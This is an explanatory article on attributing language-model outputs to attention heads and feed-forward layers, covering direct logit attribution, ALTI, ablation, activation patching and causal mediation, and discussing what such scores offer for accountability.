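# Attributing language model outputs to attention heads and feed-forward layers, and what this offers accountability

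## What a transformer's parts are and what it means to score them

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write a summary or a reply, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that stacks many similar layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one feed-forward (FFN) layer, which many papers call an MLP. Component attribution assigns each head and FFN layer a score for how much it contributed to, or caused, a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It also interests people outside that field, because an organisation that acts on a model's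 text may have to explain that text.

### From a token to a prediction

Most readers would complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To compute its own completion, a transformer first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. Each vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much of this research uses. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. Newer models typically encode position later, in the attention calculation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

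From here on, every position in the sentence has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each component takes the stream as input, computes a vector of the same length, and adds it back to the stream. Components don't overwrite earlier contributions, although a later component can add a vector that cancels one.

An attention head is the part that moves information between positions. At a given position it compares the stream there with the streams at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of those streams in proportion to the weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at position $i$ as

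$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a^{l,h}_{ij}\;x^{l-1}_j\,W^{l,h}_{OV}$$

where $x^{l-1}_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as the previous layer left it, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies across.

An FFN layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers describe it as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the associated content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention primarily routes and combines information across positions, while FFN layers often transform features and retrieve facts. This division is a tendency, but the architecture does prevent FFN layers from moving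 information between positions. Anything the model uses about "Mary", near the start of the sentence, therefore has to reach the final "to" through attention heads.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The conversion into logits is linear, so it applies to each term of the running sum separately. For a candidate token $w$ with unembedding vector $u_w$, and with $n$ the final position,

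$$\text{logit}(w)=x^0_n\cdot u_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}_n\cdot u_w+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{FFN}^{l}_n\cdot u_w$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward network (FFN). Apart from small bias terms, the logit for "Mary" is therefore the sum of 157 numbers: 144 from the heads, 12 from the FFNs and one from the embedding. Most methods for scoring components build on this sum.

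The equation leaves out normalisation. Before each block and before the final projection, the model subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, or does something close to that. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so the terms are not strictly independent. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to treat the divisor as a constant for the run under study and fold the remaining learned weights into the next matrix. This is harmless when dividing up a completed run, but only approximate when someone removes a component, because the removal also changes the divisor.

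Current models differ from GPT-2 in many details. Llama 3 shares some matrices between heads and uses a gated FFN layer, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its FFN layers into many "experts", only a few of which run for each token. Each head, FFN layer or expert still adds its output to a residual stream, so the stream is still a sum, but with more terms.

### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues turned sentences like the one about John and Mary into a test they named indirect object identification. The opening clause introduces two people. The main clause repeats the name of one, the subject, who gives something to the other, the indirect object. The correct next token is the indirect object's name, which has appeared only once. They generated their examples from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and items, each a single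 token long. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, and the task has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses it, gives practical reasons for its popularity: a one-token answer is easy to mark, the wording varies in ways the experimenter controls, and GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

Most studies of the task measure the output by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value means "Mary" is the more probable of the two. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, with the correct name ahead in 99.3% of cases. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so at 3.56 the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Its mean probability was still only 49%, because much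 of the remaining probability was spread over other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it counted a prompt as correct only when the right name was more probable than every other token, not just the other name.

One reason to use the logit difference is that it fits the sum. Replacing $u_w$ with $u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}}$ gives every component its own signed share. For experiments that replace component outputs, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) observes that most effects of such replacements add up roughly linearly in logits. Probability is exponential in the logits, so it exaggerates effects near a threshold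 and flattens them elsewhere.

However, the difference between two names' logits misses the contribution of a head that raises the logits of all names equally, perhaps because a person's name is due next. Without that head, the model might have produced "the" instead of a name.

### Four choices behind a score

An attribution score is the amount a component contributed to an output measure, relative to a baseline. The score means little until its user has chosen the set of components, the output measure, the baseline, and whether to score one output or average over many.

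Researchers can choose what counts as a component. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) allows whole attention blocks, single heads or individual parameters. It defines a component attribution as a list of scores, one per component. Adding up the scores of the components left in place predicts the output after an experimenter removes the others. The choice of component also affects how concentrated a result appears. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit make up 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but their paper counts pairs of a head and a token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the model.

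Averaging a head's scores over many prompts can hide its influence. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, scored the heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection, which means inserting hostile instructions into a model's input. Among the harmless prompts that the classifier labelled correctly, one head in the last layer gave the strongest push towards "injection" on some and the strongest push towards "benign" on others. In an average over those prompts, the two effects would offset each other, and the head might look unimportant.

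The baseline causes the most trouble in practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose the logit difference on the John and Mary sentence is 3.5. One head supplies 2.0, and everything else supplies 1.5, which stays fixed when an experimenter changes the head. The head's score is the drop in logit difference when the experimenter replaces its output with the baseline.

| What replaces the head's output | What the replacement supplies | Logit difference afterwards | Score |
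|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Its average over sentences with three unrelated names | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Its average over sentences whose answer is always "Mary" | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Its output on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" | −2.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

All four scores are for the same head and sentence, yet they range from almost zero to more than the entire logit difference. All of them are correct. The score of 0.1 is low because the replacement already carries the answer, so swapping it in removes very little. The score of 4.0 is high because the replacement supports "John", so the swap removes support for the right name and also adds support for the wrong one. A reader who sees only "head score: 4.0" cannot tell which of these situations applies.

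Wang and colleagues faced the same decision with a real model. They used averages instead of zeros because they considered zero arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and because zeroing heads gave noisy results. An average over a set of reference sentences removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have kept a very useful fact, that one of the names appears twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. They did this separately for each template to leave the grammar intact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* similarly recommends trying a range of alternative prompts, because different prompts give different information.

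### Components, inputs and training data

Researchers also score things other than components, and the differences are easiest to see in a dispute. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarize each loan applicant's file in a paragraph for the loan officer. One paragraph mentions "irregular income", and the officer refuses the loan. The applicant replies that she has had the same employer for nine years and the gap in her salary payments was parental leave.

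She would probably start with attribution to input tokens, which identifies the entries in her file that made the word "irregular" more likely. An investigator can delete the line about the gap, run the model again and see whether the word still appears. If it doesn't, she knows which entry to contest, but not how the model got from a gap to that word.

A regulator concerned about other applicants might care more about whether the model would have written "irregular" without certain training documents, such as old credit files that treat leave as an interruption of work. The direct test is to remove a document and train the model again. Doing this for each document is impractical with a large model, so researchers estimate the effect, often from gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes.

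Component attribution is meant to identify which parts of the model's computation led from the input to the output. In this case, those are the heads that carried the gap in payments from the file to the position where the model produced "irregular", and the FFN layers that raised that word's score above that of, say, "steady". This would be useful to an engineer who hopes to change the model without retraining it. A component score does not identify the disputed line in the file or the document in the training set. It is also the hardest of these results to explain to the applicant, to whom "layer 9, head 6" means nothing.

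Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the three tasks by what each scores for a given output $f(x)$. The first assigns a score $\phi_i(x)$ to an input feature, the second assigns $\psi_j(x)$ to a training example, and the third assigns $\gamma_k(x)$ to a component. They argue that the methods share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. They also think the results complement each other. For instance, attribution to inputs might show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while attribution to components uncovers neurons that encode a biased pattern.

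The equation for the logits covers only one next token, which limits its practical use in the loan example. A paragraph contains a hundred or more tokens, each with its own sum. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the production of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Investigators of the loan summary would have to pick the word "irregular" and hope that the important step happened there, when an earlier phrase may already have made that word almost inevitable.

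### Correlational and causal scores

A correlational score comes from observing the model as it runs. It can record that a head was active, that its output pointed towards "Mary", or that researchers can decode a fact from it. A causal score comes from changing the head's output and measuring the effect on the model's output. Barez and colleagues place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal, and reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that examine a model's internals and support their claims by intervention. They give the example of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. A probe may detect signs of deceptive reasoning, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

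The terms of the logit equation do not fit neatly into this scheme. Normalisation aside, a head's term is exactly the amount that the head added to the logit in one run. But the term does not determine what the model would have done without the head, because later components take the head's output as part of their input and would have behaved differently too.

Bouger and colleagues tested an influence score that can be computed by observing a model, without intervening on it. The score multiplies a head's push on the output by estimates of how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream. They then ablated the six highest-scoring heads, replacing or removing their outputs, and reran the classifier on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. When they ablated the heads that dominated on correctly detected attacks, the classifier missed 257 more attacks than before, and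 its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.912 to 0.898. Bouger and colleagues take this as evidence that the score captures a measurable causal role, and suggest that other parts of the network compensated for the loss.

Their other test supports the score less well. When they ablated the heads that scored highest on correctly accepted harmless prompts, the classifier wrongly flagged only 9 more harmless prompts but missed 138 more attacks. These heads plainly had some causal role, but it was mostly in catching attacks, not in accepting the harmless prompts on which they had scored highly.

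Intervention also relies on assumptions. In the invented case, concluding that the head caused 2.0 of the logit difference means assuming that zero fairly represents the head's absence and that no other part of the model adjusted. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and it audits ten well-known papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues.

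### Accountability

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision, have it examined, and bear the consequences. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on accountability for language models, traces the idea to Mark Bovens's account of a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which may ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The review distinguishes accountability from explainability, which it calls "description without judgement" when accountability is absent.

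People hope component scores will help meet the duty to explain. If the bank's supplier could show which parts of the model produced "irregular income", an examiner would have something to check besides the supplier's word, and an engineer would know where to start a repair. Zhang and colleagues make roughly this case in their paper on unified attribution. They note that regulation often stresses transparency and a right to an explanation, and say component attribution could locate the parts of a biased model that need adjustment. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) also connects causal knowledge of components with auditing, but warns of "explanation theater", in which plausible explanations create false confidence in a model's safety.

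Some of the hope may come from vocabulary. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, describes attribution as "assigning responsibility" to input features, internal components or training examples. Responsibility there means a share in causing an output. An attention head can have a large share, but it cannot justify itself to a forum or compensate an applicant. Those duties stay with the bank and its suppliers. The fault may also lie outside the model. If the bank's software had retrieved the wrong applicant's file, every head could have worked as usual and the summary would still have been wrong.

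Chaturvedi and colleagues are also sceptical about repair. They think language models' errors emerge from statistical training on vast and varied text, and that nobody can locate and patch them as a programmer would a bug. Much of the research on component scores is an attempt to locate these errors, and whether it succeeds depends first on how the scores behave on real models.

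## Scores read from a single forward pass

The scores that take the least compute need only one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one piece of text. An investigator saves every component's output during the run, then does arithmetic on the saved vectors. The investigator doesn't alter the model, so they don't have to write a second prompt for comparison or decide what to put in a component's place. Each component's term in a sum still has an implicit baseline, because it measures what the component added compared with adding nothing.

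### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes the terms of the logit equation as scores. Let $r$ be the residual stream at the final position, and let $d=u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}}$ be the direction that separates the two candidate names. Let $\sigma$ be the number by which the model divides the stream before computing logits. Since $r$ is the sum of the vectors $c$ that the components added,

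$$\text{logit difference}=\frac{r\cdot d}{\sigma}=\sum_{c}\frac{c\cdot d}{\sigma}$$

and each term on the right is one component's direct contribution. (The model's learned rescaling weights go into $d$.) As before, $\sigma$ stays at its value from the run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) scores the parts of small two-layer transformers in this way.

This invented example uses a stream with two entries, omits the embedding, and sets $d=(2,1)$. Four components add the vectors below, which sum to $(7,1)$. Many current models divide the stream by the root mean square of its entries, which here is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$.

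| Component | Vector added | Product with $d$ | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head that detects the repeated name | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Late head that copies "Mary" | (5, 2) | 12 | 2.4 |
| Late head that works against "Mary" | (−2, −1) | −5 | −1.0 |
| FFN layer | (5, −2) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Whole stream | (7, 1) | 15 | 3.0 |

The four scores add up to the logit difference, but subtracting one component's score from the total does not give the logit difference without that component. If the copying head added nothing, the stream would be (2, −1), the divisor would be 1.58, and the logit difference would be 1.9. Subtracting the head's score from the total gives 0.6. The two results differ only because removing the head changes the divisor, while the other three vectors stay the same. In a real model, one component usually makes up a much smaller part of the stream, so removing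 it changes the divisor less.

Positive and negative terms also cancel, which makes it harder to say how many components a prediction depends on. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and scored 46,080 units, each either an FFN neuron or one of the 64 channels in a head. Counting from the highest score down, it took a median of 53 units to reach 90% of the net total. When Oskin ignored the signs and counted towards 90% of the sum of absolute scores, the number rose to 23,971. Oskin prefers the first count, arguing that most of the cancelling contributions keep the model's internal vectors organised and have little to do with the answer. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowers that count from 53 to 24 and raises attention's apparent share from 27% to 45%, so an auditor who sees either percentage needs to know which units the analyst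 counted.

The analyst also has to choose a cut-off for which components to include. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compares circuits in a transformer that generates mathematical formulas. Direct logit attribution consistently produced larger circuits than patching, which swaps component outputs between runs, and the paper describes the cut-off as arbitrary.

### Attention weights, lengths and proximity

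An older and simpler score is the attention weight, which the model computes anyway and makes an attractive heat map. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes raw weights as the earliest signal researchers used to trace information through attention, and cites *Attention is not Explanation* (Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, 2019) as evidence that they were unreliable. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Some methods for finding important heads still use the weights.

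An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a position, but not what the head does with it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The head with a weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while the head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

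In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so that a large weight on a vector close to zero no longer gives a high score. But length doesn't capture direction, so a head that makes the answer much less likely can get the same score as one that makes it much more likely.

ALTI, which Javier Ferrando, Gerard Gállego and Marta Costa-jussà proposed in 2022, measures proximity to the sum instead. As Bouger and colleagues set it out, the proximity of a component's vector $c$ to the total $r$ is

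$$\text{proximity}(c,r)=\max\big(\lVert r\rVert_1-\lVert c-r\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A component's share is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. Applied to the four invented components, the measures disagree:

| Component | Direct contribution | Share by length | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0.0 | 15% | 0% |
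| Copying head | 2.4 | 35% | 62.5% |
| Opposing head | −1.0 | 15% | 0% |
| FFN layer | 1.6 | 35% | 37.5% |

ALTI assigns the opposing head a share of zero, although that head lowered the score of "Mary" by one logit. Neither kind of share uses $d$, so both stay the same whichever token the investigator asks about.

These scores are more useful for tracing how information moved than for finding which answer it supported. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses scores from the ALTI family to draw the main routes from the input to a prediction. For a selected head, the software shows a map of contributions beside the usual map of attention weights, because the weights may not reflect influence. Tufanov and colleagues report that the method is about 100 times as fast as typical patching-based alternatives.

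### An influence score for a prompt-injection detector

Bouger and colleagues designed their influence score to combine a share with a direction. For head $h$ in layer $k$,

$$S_{k,h}=\Delta_{k,h}\;C_{k,h}\;\alpha_k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the head's push towards "injection" and away from "benign", which is its direct contribution without the divisor. $C$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha$ is the layer's weight relative to the other layers. A head scores highly only if all three factors are large. Because the factors are multiplied, the scores no longer add up to the classifier's output.

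It is doubtful whether the extra factors help enough to justify that drawback. Bouger and colleagues repeated their six-head ablations on the same 30,000 prompts, choosing heads by push alone and then by share alone. The table gives the resulting loss in F1, so a larger number means that removing the chosen heads did more damage.

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Combined score | Push alone | Share alone |
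|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the classifier caught | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Harmless prompts that it accepted | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The combined score did best in the first group, but push alone did better in the second. Push alone still had the same problem there as the combined score, because its heads mattered mostly for catching attacks. Without them, the classifier missed 273 more attacks but correctly accepted 47 more harmless prompts. The comparison also lacks a baseline showing how much F1 falls when six heads are removed at random.

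The model is a 12-layer version of DeBERTa that labels each prompt "injection" or "benign" and does not generate text. One direction separates the two labels for every prompt, whereas a model writing a loan summary makes a new choice among many thousands of tokens at each step. Success on the detector would therefore be weak evidence that the same method works on the summary.

### Finding the heads that retrieve an answer

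Gema and colleagues tested direct contributions on models that do generate text. They were looking for the heads that retrieve an answer from a long context when the answer requires some interpretation. In their main benchmark, NoLiMa, one relevant sentence sits among 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text, and the question may share no words with it. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), splits each head's direct contribution by the position it came from. For the correct token $y$ and an earlier position $j$, the score is

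$$\phi_j=a_j\,\big(x_jW_{OV}\big)\cdot u_y$$

which is the attention weight multiplied by the support for $y$ that the head extracts from that position. LOCOS adds up $\phi_j$ over the relevant sentence and subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position therefore gets no credit.

To check the ranking, the researchers disabled the top heads by replacing each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average. They tested the models on 800 questions not used to score the heads, and measured the answers by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 intact and 0.000 without its top 50 LOCOS heads. It scored 0.292 without 50 heads from the best rival ranking, which ranks heads higher for attending to a token that matches the output. Disabling random heads made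 little difference. Five of the six models in the study fell close to zero by the time 50 LOCOS heads were disabled.

Disabling heads chosen because they raise the answer's logit will naturally lower that logit, so the test could be circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contribute just as strongly to the answer but mostly from outside the relevant sentence, and ROUGE-L stayed near its normal level. Disabling the top LOCOS heads also left recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic roughly intact, so those heads were not just generally important ones.

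Some of LOCOS's performance, though, comes from the comparison between positions rather than from the direct contributions. Keeping the comparison but replacing $\phi_j$ with attention weights gave similar results on two models. On Gemma-3-27B the attention version was clearly better, since disabling its top 20 heads cut ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. On two other long-context benchmarks, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

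The ranking is also much better at identifying a group of important heads than individual ones. Gema and colleagues compared it with activation patching, which copies one head's activation from a run with the relevant sentence into a run without it. The two methods' top-ten lists shared two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. The researchers conclude that the top heads matter collectively, but that each may not be essential. An engineer could reasonably use the ranking to decide which heads to examine, but it would not justify naming the top-ranked head as the cause of an answer.

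### Indirect effects and late layers

In the invented example, the early head that detects the repeated name has a score of zero. Yet the late head may copy "Mary" rather than "John" only because of what the early head added to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution gives such a head the same score as one that does nothing.

Gema and colleagues break down the error in a direct score. The divisor matters least, since it is roughly the same for every head at a given step and does not affect their order. Later attention heads can amplify a component's vector or cancel it, and later FFN layers can turn a vector unrelated to the answer into one that supports it. The tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that translates its stream into the terms of the final layer, partly corrects the error. On Gemma-3-27B it revealed two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed, but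 no linear map can recover what a later FFN layer does. Bouger and colleagues say the main limitation of their own score is that it lacks this translation. Its dominant heads are mostly in the last two layers.

Direct scoring favors late layers because their vectors line up more closely with the output directions. Oskin measured this advantage in a small model in September 2026. The later half of the model had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-scoring units from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% changed by removing 16 from the earlier half. By this test, direct attribution gives late layers far more credit than their effect justifies. Oskin trained the model used in this test, and reports that the pattern does not always hold in models from other developers.

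Oskin also found that removing high-scoring units lowered the answer's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their scores, because the remaining units' outputs changed. The scores were still informative, since removing the same number of random units rarely changed the prediction.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) scores components by how far they push the stream in a particular direction at one chosen layer. In four models, the late components selected this way included none of the heads that interventions had shown to be necessary. Removing the selected components reduced the signal under study by 0.174, which was not meaningfully different from the average of 0.141 for 100 random sets, given their spread. Removing the necessary heads reduced it by 0.638, more than removing any random set did. The selection also depended on the layer chosen for measurement.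 Measuring at layer 21 selected components in layers 19 to 21, while measuring at layer 15 selected components in layers 10 to 15. An analyst who measured only at layer 21 could easily have reported that the model assembles its answer in layers 19 to 21.

### Carrying credit back through the layers

Several methods are designed to include indirect effects while still observing only one run. They all treat the attention weights and FFN neuron activations as constants, fixed at their values in that run. The rest of the network is then close to linear, so a method can trace a contribution through later layers by multiplying matrices.

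*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into pieces, one for each input token or component of interest, and sends each piece forwards through the remaining layers separately. At each FFN neuron, it divides the output among the pieces using a softmax over how much each contributed to the neuron's input. The pieces' final contributions add up exactly to the logit.

Scores can add up exactly to the total and still divide the credit incorrectly. Suppose two pieces contribute +2 and −1 to a neuron's input, and the neuron raises the answer's logit by 1.0. The softmax gives the first piece 0.95 of the credit and the second 0.05, even though the second piece made the neuron fire less. A different rule could give the second piece a negative score and still produce a total of 1.0.

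Hong and colleagues' test on misleading prompts suggests that the division often works for input tokens. False information in the prompt cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as misleading raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method. On another set of questions, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models tested. These experiments did not directly test scores for heads or FFN layers.

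Layer-wise Target Propagation, from Jantsch and colleagues, starts with the unembedding vector of the chosen token and carries it back one layer at a time. At each layer, this gives the direction in the residual stream that would raise the token's logit after all the later processing, under the linear approximation. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every component, which makes the method much faster when there are many. On a set of long reading-comprehension prompts, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching and 5,452 for DePass.

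The method agrees with activation patching on the heads that matter most. Jantsch and colleagues used both methods to score all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect object prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both top-20 lists. The full rankings correlated at only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. The overall match is far closer than LOCOS achieved, although the models and tasks differ.

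However, the approximation omits effects that depend on several components together, and it misses heads that help by suppressing competing answers. The second omission appeared in another of their tests on the indirect object task, which restored the highest-ranked components first. With only a small fraction of the components restored, the right name had over 140% of its original probability, so the partial model was not reproducing the whole model's behaviour. The probability then fell as opposing components were restored. On the overall measure for this task, simply ranking heads by the size of their activations did slightly better than the approximation, at 92.9 against 86.9.

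Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, aim to recover the route as well as the scores. They treat an FFN neuron like a position in an attention head. Each has a key, which determines how strongly the model selects it, and a value, which it then supplies. Their recursion starts by crediting each component with its direct contribution. It divides that credit among the positions or neurons whose values made up the contribution, then among the earlier components that caused the model to select them, and repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

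On GPT-2 small, this method recovered all three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervening in the indirect object circuit. It also identified whether each connection ran through a head's query, key or value. The indirect object received more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 prompts. In five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention of the subject's name consistently lost credit while the first mention kept it, as expected from the known circuit.

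The recursion depends on settings that researchers have to choose. Chen and colleagues compare six versions, which differ in whether credit passes through keys alone or through queries and values as well, and in how it passes through FFN layers. They also set a floor of 0.8 in the division step, because credit would otherwise grow very large wherever positive and negative contributions almost cancel. They could check their results on the indirect object task against a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. Nobody has mapped the circuit behind "irregular income" in a loan summary, so an investigator would have to test the proposed route by changing the components along it.

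## Scores from switching off or swapping one component

An investigator can test whether a model relies on a component by changing that component's output during a run and seeing how the answer changes. The change affects later components, so the score includes the indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out. The score also depends on what the investigator replaces the original output with.

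### Ablation

Ferrando and colleagues write all these experiments in one form. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, and $f^c(x)$ the output of component $c$. The investigator forces the component's output to some other vector $\tilde h$, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures the difference:

$$\text{score}(c)=\text{diff}\Big(f(x),\;f\big(x\mid \text{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h)\big)\Big)$$

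The "do" is notation from the study of causation, and means setting a value by force rather than observing it.

Zero ablation sets $\tilde h$ to the zero vector. It needs no second prompt, but the later layers may never have received a zero vector from that component in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which is a typical value but can be a vector that the component never produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, usually one that differs in the fact under study. The component did produce that vector on real text, but the vector also carries other information from that prompt.

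Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on the FFN layers of GPT-2 small. The model still did well on the indirect object task when they ablated any single FFN layer except the first. When they ablated all the later FFN layers together, it could no longer do the task. A low ablation score therefore means that the model can do the task without the component while everything else is intact, not that the component does nothing.

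### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching applies the resampling idea to a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The investigator then takes these steps:

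1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save every component's output, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the same difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the clean run. Let the later layers recompute, and record the difference.
4. Repeat the third step for every other component.

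This procedure is called denoising because it restores one component in a corrupted run. In noising, the investigator instead runs the clean prompt and inserts one component's output from the corrupted run.

Here is an invented example with one head patched in both directions. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0, so each result is a share of that difference.

| Run | Logit difference | Effect of the head |
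|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.0 | |
| Corrupted prompt | −1.0 | |
| Corrupted prompt, head restored | 1.0 | 2.0 of 4.0, or 50% recovered |
| Clean prompt, head spoiled | 2.5 | 0.5 of 4.0, or 12.5% lost |

The first percentage measures how much the head's clean output restores the answer when the rest of the model is working from the wrong sentence. The second measures how much the model loses without the head's clean output when the rest is working from the right sentence. That loss could be small because other heads carry the same information. An engineer who hoped to stop a behaviour by disabling this head would need the 12.5% figure, and would be misled by a statement that the head "accounts for half of the effect".

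### Causal mediation and gender bias

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, statistical methods for separating the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

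Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a language model as mediators between the prompt and the output in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Anyone with access to a model can rerun the same sentence under as many interventions as they like, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

They studied gender bias, mainly in five versions of GPT-2. In one example, the model followed the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is 13.1 divided by 0.14, minus 1, or about 93. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the component the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", a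 method researchers now call activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the component at the value it had with "nurse".

One study tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", comparing the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". It replaced a head's attention weights with those from the same sentence when "she" was changed to "he". In GPT-2 small, the heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers. Intervening on ten heads, chosen one at a time for the largest additional effect, matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

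The effect is less concentrated than this suggests, because the figure for all 144 heads is a net effect. Many of the other heads reduced it, so a few strong heads could reach the total before the rest were added. Vig and colleagues also dropped sentences on which swapping the pronoun had a negative or very small total effect, leaving 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.25 on the selected sentences and 0.12 on all of them. The ten heads therefore carry the bias in sentences where the model clearly shows it.

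The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. Changing about 4% of GPT-2 small's neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. However, the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, compared with an effect of 112.3 from changing them all together.

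### Causal tracing and factual recall

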